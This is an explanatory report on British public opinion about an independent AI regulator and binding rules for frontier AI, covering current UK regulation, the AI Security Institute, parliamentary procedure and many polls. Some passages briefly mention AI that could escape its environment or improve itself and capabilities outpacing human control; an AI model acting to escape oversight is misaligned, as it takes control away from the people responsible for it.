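# Public Opinion on an Independent AI Regulator and Parliamentary Pressure for Binding Rules on Frontier AI

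## What would an independent regulator and binding rules on frontier AI mean?

The United Kingdom has no regulator dedicated to artificial intelligence and no statute written for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Surveys find that large majorities of the British public want independent regulation of AI, and a cross-party group of parliamentarians has campaigned for binding rules on the companies that build frontier models. In this debate, an independent regulator is a public body that has legal powers over AI companies and makes its decisions separately from ministers and industry. Binding rules are legal duties backed by penalties, unlike the voluntary commitments under which companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind now deal with the British government.

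An independent regulator and binding rules on frontier AI can exist without each other. A minister could enforce binding rules without an independent regulator, and a new regulator could focus on hiring software and face recognition while frontier developers faced no new requirements.

### How the UK regulates AI now

In June 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked ministers whether the AI sector needed regulation. Lord Vallance (2025), the minister, replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that AI "is not unregulated in the UK". He wrote that data protection, competition and equality law already applied to it, as did sector-specific rules, and that the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated at the point of use, meaning where somebody puts a system to work. If a bank uses a model to decide who gets a loan, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises the bank's treatment of its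 customers, the Information Commissioner's Office enforces the law on their personal data, and equality law forbids the bank to discriminate. These rules apply mainly to the bank, and a regulator may never contact the company that trained the model.

Ministers kept this position. Baroness Lloyd told the Lords in November 2025 that the UK regulates AI "on a context-specific approach". *AI regulation in the UK*, a guide by the law firm Bird & Bird, reproduces her speech.

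The regulators use their powers quite differently. According to RPC's *Part 1*, another law firm's guide, the Competition and Markets Authority began a review of AI models in May 2023 and in March 2026 outlined how businesses trying out AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) should protect consumers. The FCA runs a test environment for firms' AI products and in January 2026 opened a review of what advanced AI will mean for consumers and retail financial markets. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act against generative AI tools, including chatbots, and can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. This is the clearest example here of a binding rule on an AI product. Much of the rest is research and guidance. According to HFW's *AI in financial services*, the House of Commons Treasury Committee complained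 in January 2026 that financial regulators were taking a "wait-and-see approach" to AI and exposing the public to harm.

A harder problem for this arrangement, which Bird & Bird also identify, is that frontier models are used across sectors while each regulator watches only one. The same model may draft a solicitor's letter and write software for a hospital. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), called the legal landscape "patchy and confused" and found that no single body co-ordinates the many regulators involved. The committee also objected that large developers can pass liability to the businesses that deploy their systems, which often have fewer resources and are badly placed to spot faults in a model they did not build. Its evidence came largely from everyday uses, such as profiling prisoners, flagging workers for disciplinary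 action and recognising faces in public places. The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee addressed frontier AI in particular in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), concluding that the UK "does not have a legislative framework" for the safety and governance of frontier AI.

One bill before Parliament could change this slightly. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill sets security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and in October 2026 ministers tabled a new clause to it. Elle Smith, a critic of the clause, argued in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026) that it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and make them test their models, because a developer could count as a "critical supplier" once an energy company or data centre used its model. On that reading, a frontier model that no essential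 service relied on would seem to fall outside the power. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments to the bill on 24 November (Business Quarter, *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges*, 2026), but the bill was still not law six days later, when the Prime Minister's Office promised in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that the government "will pass" it.

### What the AI Security Institute does

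The government's main instrument for frontier AI is the AI Security Institute (AISI), which Rishi Sunak's government founded in 2023. Its more than 100 technical specialists test the capabilities, risks and safeguards of the most advanced models, before release where possible. Its directors also brief ministers. In November 2026, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell warned in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* that AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them, though they called this highly uncertain.

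AISI is a research organisation inside a government department. It has no power to demand a model, fine a company or stop a release. Even if Parliament gave it those powers, it would not be independent of ministers, because it is part of government.

AISI's access to models depends on the companies' consent, which the government has to keep securing. The Minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told the Commons in October that officials had spent several weeks working with the developers and the US government to "retain access" to the most powerful models before release. The talks succeeded, and AISI was by then evaluating Google's Gemini 4 Argon among others. The voluntary system therefore does produce real tests of current models, but the need for talks suggests that access was not secure.

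According to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee access to new models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the public body and the company disagree about safety. A legal power would matter most in the last case. Suppose AISI's testers conclude that a new model would help an unskilled person break into a hospital's network, but the developer's own testers think the danger is small. Today the developer can release the model anyway. A regulator with the power to halt deployment could order the company to wait, and the company would then have to comply, appeal to a court or face a penalty.

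A counterargument is that the UK needs the models more than the developers need the UK. Smith points out that Britain has no general-purpose developer and depends on American and Chinese models, including for finding weaknesses in its own software. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. The UK had no frontier AI statute, so its figure doesn't show how many releases such a statute would delay or prevent. The gap between the UK and the EU, which does have an AI law, is a better guide, though it may have other causes.

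For now the government relies on AI companies to cooperate voluntarily. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked them to be transparent and responsible and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, according to the Prime Minister's Office. A company could refuse the request and the offer without breaking any law.

### Four different demands

People who say they want AI regulated may want different things. Campaigners, journalists and pollsters often treat at least four separate demands as one, and a person can support one of them and oppose another without contradiction.

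The loosest demand is for an AI law of any kind, which might be very narrow. For example, a statute could require the maker of an image generator to block requests for sexualised pictures of real people, and do nothing else. That would be a binding rule on an AI company, but it would barely affect frontier models.

Calls for a single regulator for all AI concern who enforces the rules. A company selling software that ranks job applicants might have to register the software with the new body, provide evidence that it does not discriminate, and answer to the body's inspectors. Such a company now deals with several regulators or none. RPC describe a private member's bill in the Lords that would have set up a single AI Authority. The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants both a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator, with bans on the most dangerous uses and lighter, risk-based rules for others.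 A single regulator would deal with thousands of businesses, most of which have never trained a model.

Binding duties on frontier developers would fall on perhaps a dozen companies. Labour promised such rules in its 2024 manifesto. Under such a law, OpenAI might have to give government testers access to a new model some weeks before release and report any serious incident by a fixed deadline, while a hospital using an AI tool to read scans would notice no change. Most of the ten gaps that the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified concern statutory access to models, independent checks on safety claims, controls on how developers use a model internally before release, mandatory incident reports and a power to halt deployment. Parliament could give these powers to a minister, an existing body or AISI instead of creating a new regulator, and its choice would determine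 how independent the enforcement was.

A British regulator would have limited reach because, as the same committee notes, companies headquartered in the United States and China develop most of the advanced models, outside British jurisdiction. It would have no power to enter an office in San Francisco, but it could fine a company that does business in the UK or keep its product off the British market. That threat is only as strong as the company's wish to sell there. It is weaker still for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because the developer has little control over them after release.

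A ban on superintelligence differs from frontier duties, which allow a company to build a more powerful model if it meets certain conditions. A ban would stop the company from training a superintelligent model at all, even if it planned to keep the model in its own laboratory. Superintelligence means AI that would exceed human ability across most or all kinds of thinking, though bills and polls define it in different ways. Since there is no agreed test for it, the law would have to use a proxy, such as the amount of computing power used in training or a list of forbidden capabilities. A purely British ban would bind a laboratory in London but not its rivals in California and Beijing, so the idea makes most sense as part of an international agreement.

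Two similar positions do not go as far as this one. The Joint Committee on Human Rights would ban certain uses of AI, but this would not limit how capable a model may become. Burnham's principle that humans must always retain control over AI systems sets a condition on development, but a company could accept it and keep building.

### Who can make law at Westminster

A bill becomes law when both the House of Commons and the House of Lords have passed it and the monarch has given assent. In each house it goes through a formal introduction (first reading), a debate on its general principles (second reading), line-by-line scrutiny in committee, a report stage where members can propose further changes, and a final vote. The two houses then pass amendments back and forth until they agree.

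The government dominates this process because it controls most of Parliament's time. The Commons' standing orders give government business precedence at every sitting, with limited exceptions. These include 13 Fridays in a session for private members' bills, which are introduced by members who are not ministers. Few of these bills become law without government support, since a handful of opponents can keep talking until a Friday's debating time runs out, and only ministers can readily find more time for the bill. Peers can introduce such bills too, but these also need time in the Commons. The Lords bill for an AI Authority stopped at its first reading. A government with a Commons majority can also expect to win most votes.

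Backbenchers, who hold no government or opposition front-bench post, have more success attaching their ideas to a bill that ministers already want. *Alex Sobel's amendment*, a new clause the Labour MP proposed for the cyber bill, would allow ministers to take "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres, or the AI systems in them, in an emergency. An amendment must fall within the subject of the bill, and in the Commons the Speaker chooses which ones come to a vote at report stage. Even an amendment with no chance of passing obliges a minister to explain in Parliament why the government opposes it. Peers have more room to amend bills, because no party has a majority in the Lords and the house does not select amendments in this way. They can send a bill back with changes and can usually delay it for about a year, after which the Commons can pass it without their consent.

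Select committees, the cross-party groups that investigate a subject and report on it, cannot legislate, but they can influence the government through evidence and publicity. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has seven Labour members, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats, so ministers cannot easily dismiss its reports as the opposition's work. The government normally has two months to respond to a committee's recommendations and is free to reject all of them. Committees can also question ministers in public. The Prime Minister appears before the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the committee chairs. At its session on 30 November 2026, the chair of the business committee pressed the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, on whether AI companies would accept the government's principles. Burnham replied that some people in the industry had told him intervention was needed.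 *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Liam Byrne, 2026) contains the transcript.

### How a representative survey works

Public opinion enters this process mostly through surveys, typically of one or two thousand adults. A nationally representative survey tries to make its sample resemble the adult population. One slow and expensive method is to pick addresses at random from a national list and ask people there to take part. Most British political polls use a cheaper method. The polling company keeps a panel of people who have signed up to answer questions online, and invites members until it has the right numbers by age, sex, region and often education or past vote.

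The sample never matches the population exactly, so the pollster weights it. Each respondent's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. Suppose graduates make up 40% of adults but 60% of the sample. Each graduate then counts as 0.67 of a person (40 ÷ 60) and each non-graduate as 1.5 (60 ÷ 40). If 80% of graduates and 60% of non-graduates support an AI regulator, overall support is 72% before weighting and 68% after.

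Chance alone gives a simple random sample of 1,000 people a margin of error of up to about three percentage points either way, and a sample of 2,000 about two. Weighting widens the margin somewhat, and the figure is only a rough guide for online panels because their members volunteered. Weighting also corrects only for characteristics the pollster has measured. If people who join online panels are more comfortable with technology than others of the same age and education, adjusting for age and education will not remove the difference.

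## How much of the British public supports an independent AI regulator?

Between about 60% and 90% of British adults support independent regulation of AI, depending largely on the question. Nearly everyone says independent regulation is important. Fewer people choose a regulator when asked who is most responsible for safety, and fewer back creating a new agency.

### Do people want a regulator?

The highest figure comes from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a think tank that studies the social effects of data and AI and argues for stricter rules. In its late-2025 poll of a nationally representative sample of 1,928 UK adults, 89% said it was important to regulate AI independently and 1% said it was "not at all" important, according to *Great (public) expectations* by the institute's Imogen Parker (2025). *UK public wants independent AI regulation and regulator, survey indicates* (Hersey, 2025)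 notes that the results appeared in early December, a day after the technology minister had all but dismissed a general AI bill.

In the trade press, CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation* reported 89% support for "an independent regulator for AI, equipped with enforcement powers", a more specific demand than the one Parker describes. Respondents who called independent regulation important could have wanted a single new AI regulator or been content with existing regulators such as Ofcom. The reference to enforcement powers seems to come from a separate question in the same poll, which also found 89% support.

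In an older poll, from March 2023, the research company Public First found that 62% of 2,000 UK adults supported a new government agency to regulate new AI models, similar to the one that licenses medicines. The Alan Turing Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2023) cites this result. The question is the closest match to the demand for a single AI regulator, and support was 27 points below the Ada Lovelace figure. Wording may not explain the whole gap, because the polls were more than two and a half years apart and some people who want a regulator may not want a government agency.

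In a joint survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 58% of respondents chose an independent regulator when asked who should be most responsible for ensuring that AI is used safely, and 58% chose the companies developing the technology (Ada Lovelace Institute, *How do people feel about AI?*, 2025). The National Centre for Social Research (NatCen) questioned 3,513 UK adults from its randomly recruited panel between 25 October and 24 November 2024, and 62% of those invited took part.

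Respondents could choose more than one answer, and 58% chose the developer while 58% chose an independent regulator. The report's summary states that 58% believe both should be responsible, but the two results show only that at least 16% chose both (58 + 58 − 100). The real overlap could be much larger. Someone who chose both may want the developer to make a product safe and an outside body to check it. The 42% who did not choose a regulator do not necessarily oppose one, since they may think independent regulation is important but hold someone else most responsible.

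Diffusion's *UK AI Compass Report* describes a 2026 survey that asked 2,911 UK adults to choose between safety and economic opportunity on six issues, including independent oversight. Opinion was almost evenly split on digital identity and on access to health service data. On the other four issues, including oversight, people chose the side favouring regulation by at least three to one, or 75% of those who took a side. That 75% lies between the Public First and Ada Lovelace figures. The result is also good evidence that support for regulation persists when people have to weigh it against economic opportunity.

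### What powers should it have?

In the 2024 survey, people rated how important it was for the government or independent regulators, and not only private companies, to have four powers over AI: stopping the use of a harmful product, monitoring risks, setting safety standards and obtaining safety information from developers. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that 88% thought the power to stop a harmful product was important. More than 75% called such powers "very important". Few people answered "don't know", which suggests that most had a view. However, the question didn't mention any downsides to these powers.

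The institute's 2025 poll produced similar results. Parker reports that 89% supported a power to halt the use and distribution of harmful AI tools, 85% supported a power to remove them from public access, and 82% supported mandatory safety testing.

These powers go well beyond the present voluntary system. But the 2024 question was about AI products, and most people probably take that to mean something they might use, such as a chatbot or a program that reads medical scans. A model that a company runs only inside its own laboratory is not a product in that sense. The answers therefore support a power to withdraw a dangerous chatbot more clearly than they support controls on companies' internal use of models, which the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also found missing.

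Some of the 2025 questions did include a trade-off. Of Parker's respondents, 89% agreed that companies should hold back AI products until someone has proved them safe, "even if this slows things down". Nearly three-quarters agreed that some uses should be restricted or banned on ethical or social grounds despite their economic benefits. Only 38% thought it important to keep up with other countries on AI if that meant lighter rules.

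Two children's charities found almost as much support for checks before release. The polling company Savanta (2026) interviewed 2,204 UK adults online between 6 and 9 March 2026 for the Internet Watch Foundation, which finds and removes images of child sexual abuse online. The Foundation's *'Dangerous' AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reported that 78% agreed AI companies should have to test for harms before putting a product on the market. The NSPCC's *Over three quarters of the UK public want child safety checks* (2025) also reported 78% support for child safety checks on new generative AI products, even if they delayed release. Both charities were campaigning for such checks, and neither asked who should carry them out.

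### Support for AI laws in general

Respondents to the 2024 survey also picked from a list any measures that would make them more comfortable with AI. The most popular, at 72%, was laws and regulations that ban certain uses and guide the rest. Procedures for appealing against a decision made by AI came second, at 65%, and 61% wanted information about how a system had reached a decision about them.

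The same list included an assurance from a government regulator that the AI was acceptable. In the AI chapter of *British Social Attitudes* (2025), NatCen compared the answers by political outlook and found that between 54% and 58% of each group chose this option. A regulator's approval therefore reassures a majority, but fewer people than laws do. The option said "government regulator", so it does not measure views on an independent one.

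The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the government department responsible for AI policy, has since run a much larger survey. It wrote to a random sample of addresses and collected 30,698 usable responses from people aged 16 and over between 18 November 2025 and 31 March 2026. At least one person replied from 25% of households. DSIT (2026) found that 80% agreed that government legislation was needed to make AI systems safer, including 59% who strongly agreed. Smaller majorities agreed that it was needed to make AI development more transparent (78%), reduce bias (71%) and prevent AI from replacing jobs (71%).

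The 80% figure is probably the most useful single result on AI laws. The sample is very large, and DSIT, which sponsored the survey, had little reason to want a high figure because its minister had just played down the prospect of a general AI bill. But the questionnaire has no question about an independent regulator, so the 80% may include people who would leave enforcement to ministers.

In the Internet Watch Foundation's poll, 82% supported regulation to make AI "safe by design", and Diffusion found that 85% wanted stronger laws to make AI safe. The differences between 72%, 80%, 82% and 85% probably mean little, because the surveys used different questions. The lowest figure, 72%, comes from the question about comfort, and someone who thinks a law is necessary may doubt that it would make them more comfortable.

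### Distrust of companies and of government

People who distrust AI companies have a reason to want someone else to check their products. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's 2025 poll, 51% did not trust large technology companies to act in the public interest. Parker applies that figure to technology companies including social media companies, but Mr Branding's *Only 44% Of UK Public Trust Tech Companies* (2025), a blog's copy of the institute's press release, gives a separate figure of 69% for social media companies.

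Respondents trusted the government no more than the large technology companies, with 59% saying they did not trust it. Parker reports that 84% were concerned that the government would put the technology sector's needs before the public's when regulating AI. This is the best evidence that people care about independence from ministers as well as from industry. Because AISI is part of government, it could not settle people's concern about the government.

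DSIT's survey found more trust in government, though its questions covered different tasks. In it, 60% trusted government departments to keep personal data safe, compared with 35% for big technology companies and 18% for social media companies. But only 38% trusted ministers and MPs to give accurate information about science and technology. People may trust civil servants to keep their data safe and still doubt that politicians would stand up to a large company.

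### Class, ethnicity, age and politics

The 2024 survey recorded household income and education rather than occupational class. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that 68% of people on lower incomes were uncomfortable with AI making decisions that affect their lives, compared with 63% of the public. People on lower incomes were also more likely to think that the drawbacks of a particular use of AI outweighed its benefits.

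Poorer people were nevertheless less likely to say that laws would make them more comfortable. In NatCen's analysis in *British Social Attitudes*, which accounted for age, ethnicity, education, digital skills and political outlook, people in households with more than £1,500 a month, adjusted for household size, had about 1.7 times the odds (the share who chose an option divided by the share who did not) of choosing laws. For example, if 65% of poorer people chose laws, about 76% of better-off people would do so. The ratio for approval by a government regulator was almost the same. People with degrees and people with basic digital skills were also more likely to choose both measures.

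This does not necessarily mean that poorer people oppose regulation. Someone who expects AI to be used against them in a benefits claim may doubt that any law would make them comfortable with it, and so leave the box empty. The survey does not distinguish that person from someone who thinks there are already too many rules. The first explanation is consistent with Parker's finding from the 2025 poll that the people most likely to expect harm from AI, including those without higher education and those less confident with technology, also felt least able to influence how it is governed.

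Attitudes to some uses of AI differ widely between ethnic groups. In the 2024 survey, 57% of Black people and 52% of Asian people were concerned about facial recognition in policing, compared with 39% of the public. But 80% of both groups thought general-purpose chatbots were beneficial, compared with 63% of the public. NatCen found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups in their views on regulation after controlling for income, age and other characteristics.

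That is weak evidence that no difference exists. Only 198 respondents were Black, even though NatCen invited every Black member of its panel. If 72% of otherwise similar people chose laws, the result would be consistent with a figure among Black people anywhere from about 59% to 82%. The Asian sample was larger, at 433, but combined people of Indian, Pakistani, Bangladeshi, Chinese and other backgrounds.

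Age makes a clearer difference. People over 55 were more likely to hold a regulator, rather than the companies, responsible for safe use, while people aged 18 to 44 leaned towards the companies. The two institutes' November 2022 survey found the same pattern. According to the Alan Turing Institute, 25% of people aged 18 to 24 chose an independent regulator and 43% chose the companies, while 52% of those aged 65 to 74 chose the regulator. In 2024, older people were also more likely to say that laws would reassure them. Young people may trust the companies more, or they may think that whoever builds a product should answer for it, which is compatible with strict regulation.

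Political outlook makes less difference than any of these factors. NatCen placed respondents on a left-right scale based on their views about the economy and inequality. AI laws would reassure 76% of the most left-wing third and 70% of the most right-wing third. On a second scale, which measures views on personal freedom and social order, the laws would reassure 77% at the libertarian end and 67% at the authoritarian end. This broad support is unusual for a question about regulating business and helps explain why politicians from several parties can campaign for them.

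### The questions side by side

In the table below, quotation marks enclose wording taken from the published results or questionnaires, and the other questions are condensed.

| Survey | Fieldwork and sample | Question or statement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada Lovelace Institute poll, reported by Parker | Late 2025, 1,928 UK adults | How important is independent regulation of AI? | 89% important |
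| Same poll | Same | Government or regulators should be able to halt the use of harmful AI tools | 89% support |
| Same poll | Same | Concern about government putting the technology sector "ahead of the public when regulating AI" | 84% concerned |
| Same poll | Same | Trust in large technology companies "to act in the public interest" | 51% do not trust them |
| Ada Lovelace and Turing survey, reported by Ada Lovelace Institute | 25 October to 24 November 2024, 3,513 UK adults | "What would make you more comfortable with AI technologies being used?" (any number of answers) | 72% laws and regulations |
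| Same survey | Same | Importance of government or regulators having the power to "stop the use of an AI product if it causes harm" | 88% important |
| Same survey | Same | Who should be "most responsible for ensuring AI is used safely"? | 58% an independent regulator, 58% the companies |
| Earlier Ada Lovelace and Turing survey, reported by Alan Turing Institute | November 2022, adults in Great Britain | What would make people more comfortable with AI? (any number of answers) | 62% laws and regulations |
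| Same survey | Same | Who should be "most responsible for ensuring AI is used safely"? (up to two answers) | 41% an independent regulator |
| Public First poll, cited by Alan Turing Institute | March 2023, 2,000 UK adults | Support for a new government agency to regulate new AI models | 62% support |
| Government survey by DSIT | 18 November 2025 to 31 March 2026, 30,698 people aged 16 and over in the UK | "Government legislation for AI is needed to" make AI systems safer | 80% agree |
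| Internet Watch Foundation poll | 6 to 9 March 2026, 2,204 UK adults | Government should regulate so that AI systems are "safe by design and futureproofed from causing harm" | 82% agree |
| Same poll | Same | Companies should have to test for AI-related harms "before products are released to market" | 78% agree |
| Diffusion survey | 2026, 2,911 UK adults | Stronger laws to make AI safe | 85% want them |

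### Has support grown?

Parker wrote in December 2025 that the public had "never wanted regulation more". The evidence for a rise is that the share of people who said laws would make them more comfortable with AI grew from 62% in 2022 to 72% in 2024. The option was worded the same way in both years, and a ten-point change is too large to be due to chance alone.

The two surveys differed in several ways, however. The 2022 survey listed seven measures and covered Great Britain, while the 2024 survey listed eight and added Northern Ireland. People in Northern Ireland were only 4% of the 2024 sample, too few to produce a ten-point rise. A bigger problem is that the surveys questioned different people and recruited them differently. The 2024 survey deliberately included extra people on low incomes, people with few digital skills, and people from Black and Asian backgrounds, and used weighting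 to correct for this. The Ada Lovelace Institute itself describes comparisons between the surveys as indicative rather than conclusive.

A real rise is still the more likely explanation. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025) points out that the 2022 survey took place before the release of ChatGPT. By late 2024, 40% of the public had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot. Concern also grew about every use of AI that both surveys covered. For example, the share worried about AI deciding who qualifies for welfare benefits rose from 44% to 59%. This fits the increase in demand for laws, but it isn't independent confirmation because it comes from the same two samples.

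The apparent growth in support for a regulator, from 41% to 58%, is much less certain. In 2022 people could name at most two bodies as most responsible for safe use, so the shares could not add up to more than 200%. In 2024 the shares for the regulator, the companies, international standards bodies and a committee including citizens added up to about 180%, before counting scientists, the government and the organisations using AI. Respondents in 2024 could therefore probably give more than two answers, which would raise the regulator's share even if nobody had changed their mind.

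Support for a power to stop harmful products was 88% in 2024 and 89% in 2025. The questions were similar but not identical, and support was already so high that it had little room to grow. DSIT intends to run its survey every year. If it keeps the legislation question, the 2026/27 results will allow the first comparison between two large random samples of the public, though they will measure demand for laws, not for an independent regulator.

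## What does the British public want done about the most powerful AI?

Most British adults support strict rules on the most powerful AI, and a smaller majority would ban AI that is smarter than humans. The main evidence for this is a single poll from January 2025. Worry about AI has risen a lot since 2024, but hardly anyone names it as the most important issue facing the country.

### The ControlAI poll

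YouGov polled 2,344 UK adults online on 16 and 17 January 2025 and weighted the answers to represent all adults. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on superintelligence, commissioned the poll. The table below shortens the questions, which come from ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) and Perrigo's Time magazine article, *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does* (2025).

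| Measure | Support |
|---|---|
| Developers must prove their systems are safe before release | 87% |
| AISI must test advanced models | 82% |
| Companies are legally accountable for harm from AI | 82% |
| Monitoring of large computing clusters | 76% |
| Ban on AI that can escape from its environment | 75% |
| AISI gets a basis in law and the power to act as a regulator | 74% |
| Halt to the quick development of superintelligence | 73% |
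| Licensing regime | 71% |
| Ban on AI that can make itself smarter or more powerful | 63% |
| Ban on "smarter-than-human" AI | 60% |

The margin of error is about two points, so the difference between 71% and 74% means little, but the difference between 87% and 60% is real. People were keener on conditions a company could meet than on bans that would stop it building something at all.

The most popular measure, a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe, is not specific to frontier AI. It could also cover a small company selling an app that marks homework.

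Monitoring computing clusters is much closer to a rule on frontier AI. Training a frontier model takes a very large number of chips, so a government that watched the biggest clusters would know who could train one. Few respondents can have thought about this before YouGov asked, so the 76% probably reflects a general wish for oversight more than a considered view about data centres.

The 73% is hard to interpret because ControlAI describes it as support for "halting the quick development of superintelligence", which could mean stopping the work or slowing it down. Someone who would accept gradual development with checks might have agreed. The 60% who would outlaw smarter-than-human AI are a better guide to support for a ban, though respondents may have understood "smarter-than-human" differently, as anything from a chatbot that writes better letters than they do to a machine that outthinks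 every scientist.

ControlAI presents the 74% as support for stopping superintelligence by turning AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, into a regulator. According to Perrigo, the result was about Labour's election pledge to establish the institute in law and give it a regulator's powers. Someone could support that pledge because they want the institute's safety tests to have consequences, without having a view on superintelligence. The 74% also doesn't show support for an *independent* regulator, since AISI could gain these powers and remain part of the government.

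ControlAI was campaigning for these measures when it commissioned the poll, which may have affected the questions and therefore the answers. The results are still good evidence that in early 2025 most people would accept binding rules on frontier developers when a pollster described the rules, but weaker evidence that people had formed these opinions before the poll.

### Worry, distrust and support for a policy

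Many later polls asked how people felt about AI or the companies that make it. The answers don't measure support for regulation, because a person can worry about AI, or distrust the companies, without wanting any particular rule.

On 10 September 2026, YouGov (2026) asked whether AI ending all human life was a realistic prospect. Someone who thinks it is might want a ban on superintelligence, or might think a British ban pointless because American and Chinese companies would carry on. On 25 September, YouGov (2026) asked how much confidence people had in AI companies to control their models and prevent their use in hacking confidential data. Someone with no confidence at all might want a new regulator, longer prison sentences for hackers, or better security at their bank.

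#### Worry

The best measure of worry over time comes from the Office for National Statistics (ONS, 2026). In June 2026 it questioned 3,510 people aged 16 and over in Great Britain, selected at random from those who had answered its earlier surveys. 38% thought AI brought more risks than benefits, up 13 points from 25% in August 2024. Only 13% thought it brought more benefits than risks, and 43% thought the two were equal. The share who did not know fell by only five points over the same period, so some of the rise must have come from people who used to think the benefits at least matched the risks.

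ONS also asked people whether AI would benefit them personally. The share who disagreed rose from 14% in November 2023 to 20% in August 2025 and 27% in June 2026. The share who agreed was 38% in the first survey, 41% in the second (ONS, 2025) and 36% in the third. The share who neither agreed nor disagreed fell from 47% to 37% over the whole period, so it seems that many people without a firm opinion became sceptical while most of the optimists remained optimistic. ONS changed its definition of AI slightly between surveys, for instance by adding self-driving vehicles to the examples, but this is unlikely to explain such large changes.

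In September 2026, after reported incidents with AI agents and a week of public warnings about AI, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* described growing concern. Ipsos' *Britain's tech anxiety reaches record levels as public scepticism grows* (2026) described a similar trend for technology in general. The warnings cannot explain the 13-point rise that ONS measured, because its interviews had finished in June, but they may well have added to people's worry.

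Much of the worry is about everyday harms that have little to do with superintelligence. When ONS asked people how AI could make their own lives worse, 81% said it could make fake news and information hard to recognise, 77% mentioned the use of their personal data without consent, and 63% mentioned cybercrime. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reported that seven in ten people were worried about AI's economic effects, and six in ten thought it would eliminate more jobs than it created. Stricter rules on frontier models might reduce some of these harms, such as cybercrime, but would do little to stop employers such as call centres from replacing staff with chatbots.

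When YouGov asked in December 2025, 75% of respondents said they were concerned that AI could pose a threat to humanity. But people seldom think of this risk first, or at least they didn't in autumn 2023, when the government hosted an international summit on AI safety. YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* found then that when AI came up, 18% of Britons thought first of the risks to humanity's survival, while 50% thought first of its effects on everyday life, such as jobs and society.

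In October 2026 YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reported that half of Britons used AI every week despite their concerns, especially about privacy and trust. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) found that 42% deliberately limit their use, largely because of privacy and security. The two groups may overlap, since someone can use a chatbot every week but not share their medical records with it.

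#### Distrust of companies

Distrust of AI companies is widespread, but it is unclear whether it has grown. Perrigo reports that only 9% of respondents in ControlAI's January 2025 poll trusted technology chief executives to act in the public interest when discussing AI regulation. In October 2026, Hale wrote in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* that three in five Britons were not fans of the AI giants.

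The two figures measure different things, so they do not form a trend. A person can dislike a company and still believe that it tests its products properly. The 91% who did not say they trusted chief executives may also include people with no opinion.

People distrust the technology too. In YouGov's December 2025 survey, 18% trusted AI systems to make decisions or take actions, and 72% would not trust AI to act on their behalf without approval. This matters more as companies sell AI agents that can spend a customer's money or send emails for them. Requiring agents to get approval before acting would address this distrust directly, but the rule would only cover how products behave, so a company could follow it while building ever more capable models.

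#### Support for a named policy

The best 2026 result on policy comes from the King's College London survey. According to ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI*, two-thirds of the public wanted close regulation of AI companies even if it slowed development. The result is more convincing because it includes this trade-off. However, it covers AI companies in general, so it does not show how many people want a licensing system for frontier models or a ban on superintelligence.

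Two-thirds is well below the 87% in ControlAI's poll who wanted proof of safety before release. The gap does not necessarily mean support has fallen, because the questions differed and only the King's question is known to have mentioned slower development. ControlAI's poll was a single survey, so it cannot show whether support for frontier rules has risen along with worry since January 2025. A rise seems likely, but frightened people could also put more effort into avoiding AI than into demanding new laws.

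Many people are also unsure what they think. Between 16 and 22 April 2026, King's College London asked 2,000 people in the UK whether they agreed with general statements about AI. Of these, 41% were afraid of it and 24% thought it was positive for humanity, but between about a quarter and a third answered "don't know" to each statement. If so many people cannot say whether AI is good or bad, their answers to detailed questions about licensing and computing clusters are probably easy to change.

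### Where AI ranks among other issues

AI has very low salience among the British public, meaning that it matters little to people compared with other issues. Every month the polling company Ipsos asks British adults to name the most important issue facing the country in their own words. In Ipsos' *Issues Index August 2026* (2026), 24% of the 995 adults interviewed between 5 and 11 August named immigration, 16% the economy and 11% inflation. Five people named AI or technology, which rounds up to 1%.

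Even when people can name several important issues, AI is not among the eleven they name most often. Ipsos' *Issues Index July 2026* (2026) puts immigration first at 43%, with unemployment, education and crime at the bottom of the eleven at 11% each. A person may, without contradiction, tell one pollster that AI developers should have to prove their products safe and tell another that the country's main problems are immigration and prices. The second answer is probably a better guide to what would decide that person's vote.

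Ipsos did its August interviews before the September warnings, so AI's share may have risen since. The usual concerns still led in a survey ONS (2026) ran between 7 October and 1 November, in which 90% saw the cost of living as an important issue, 79% the National Health Service and 71% the economy. These have been the top three answers since ONS first asked the question in 2022. The ONS report gives no figure for AI. Respondents pick from a list, and if AI was not listed, they had no easy way to choose it.

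Some concern about AI may be recorded as concern about other issues. The share of people who told ONS that employment was an important issue rose from 31% in June 2024 to 54% in June 2026, and was 51% in the autumn. In the June survey, nearly half of people under 50 thought AI could put their job at risk, and people with that worry may well choose "employment". But a weak labour market could produce the same rise on its own.

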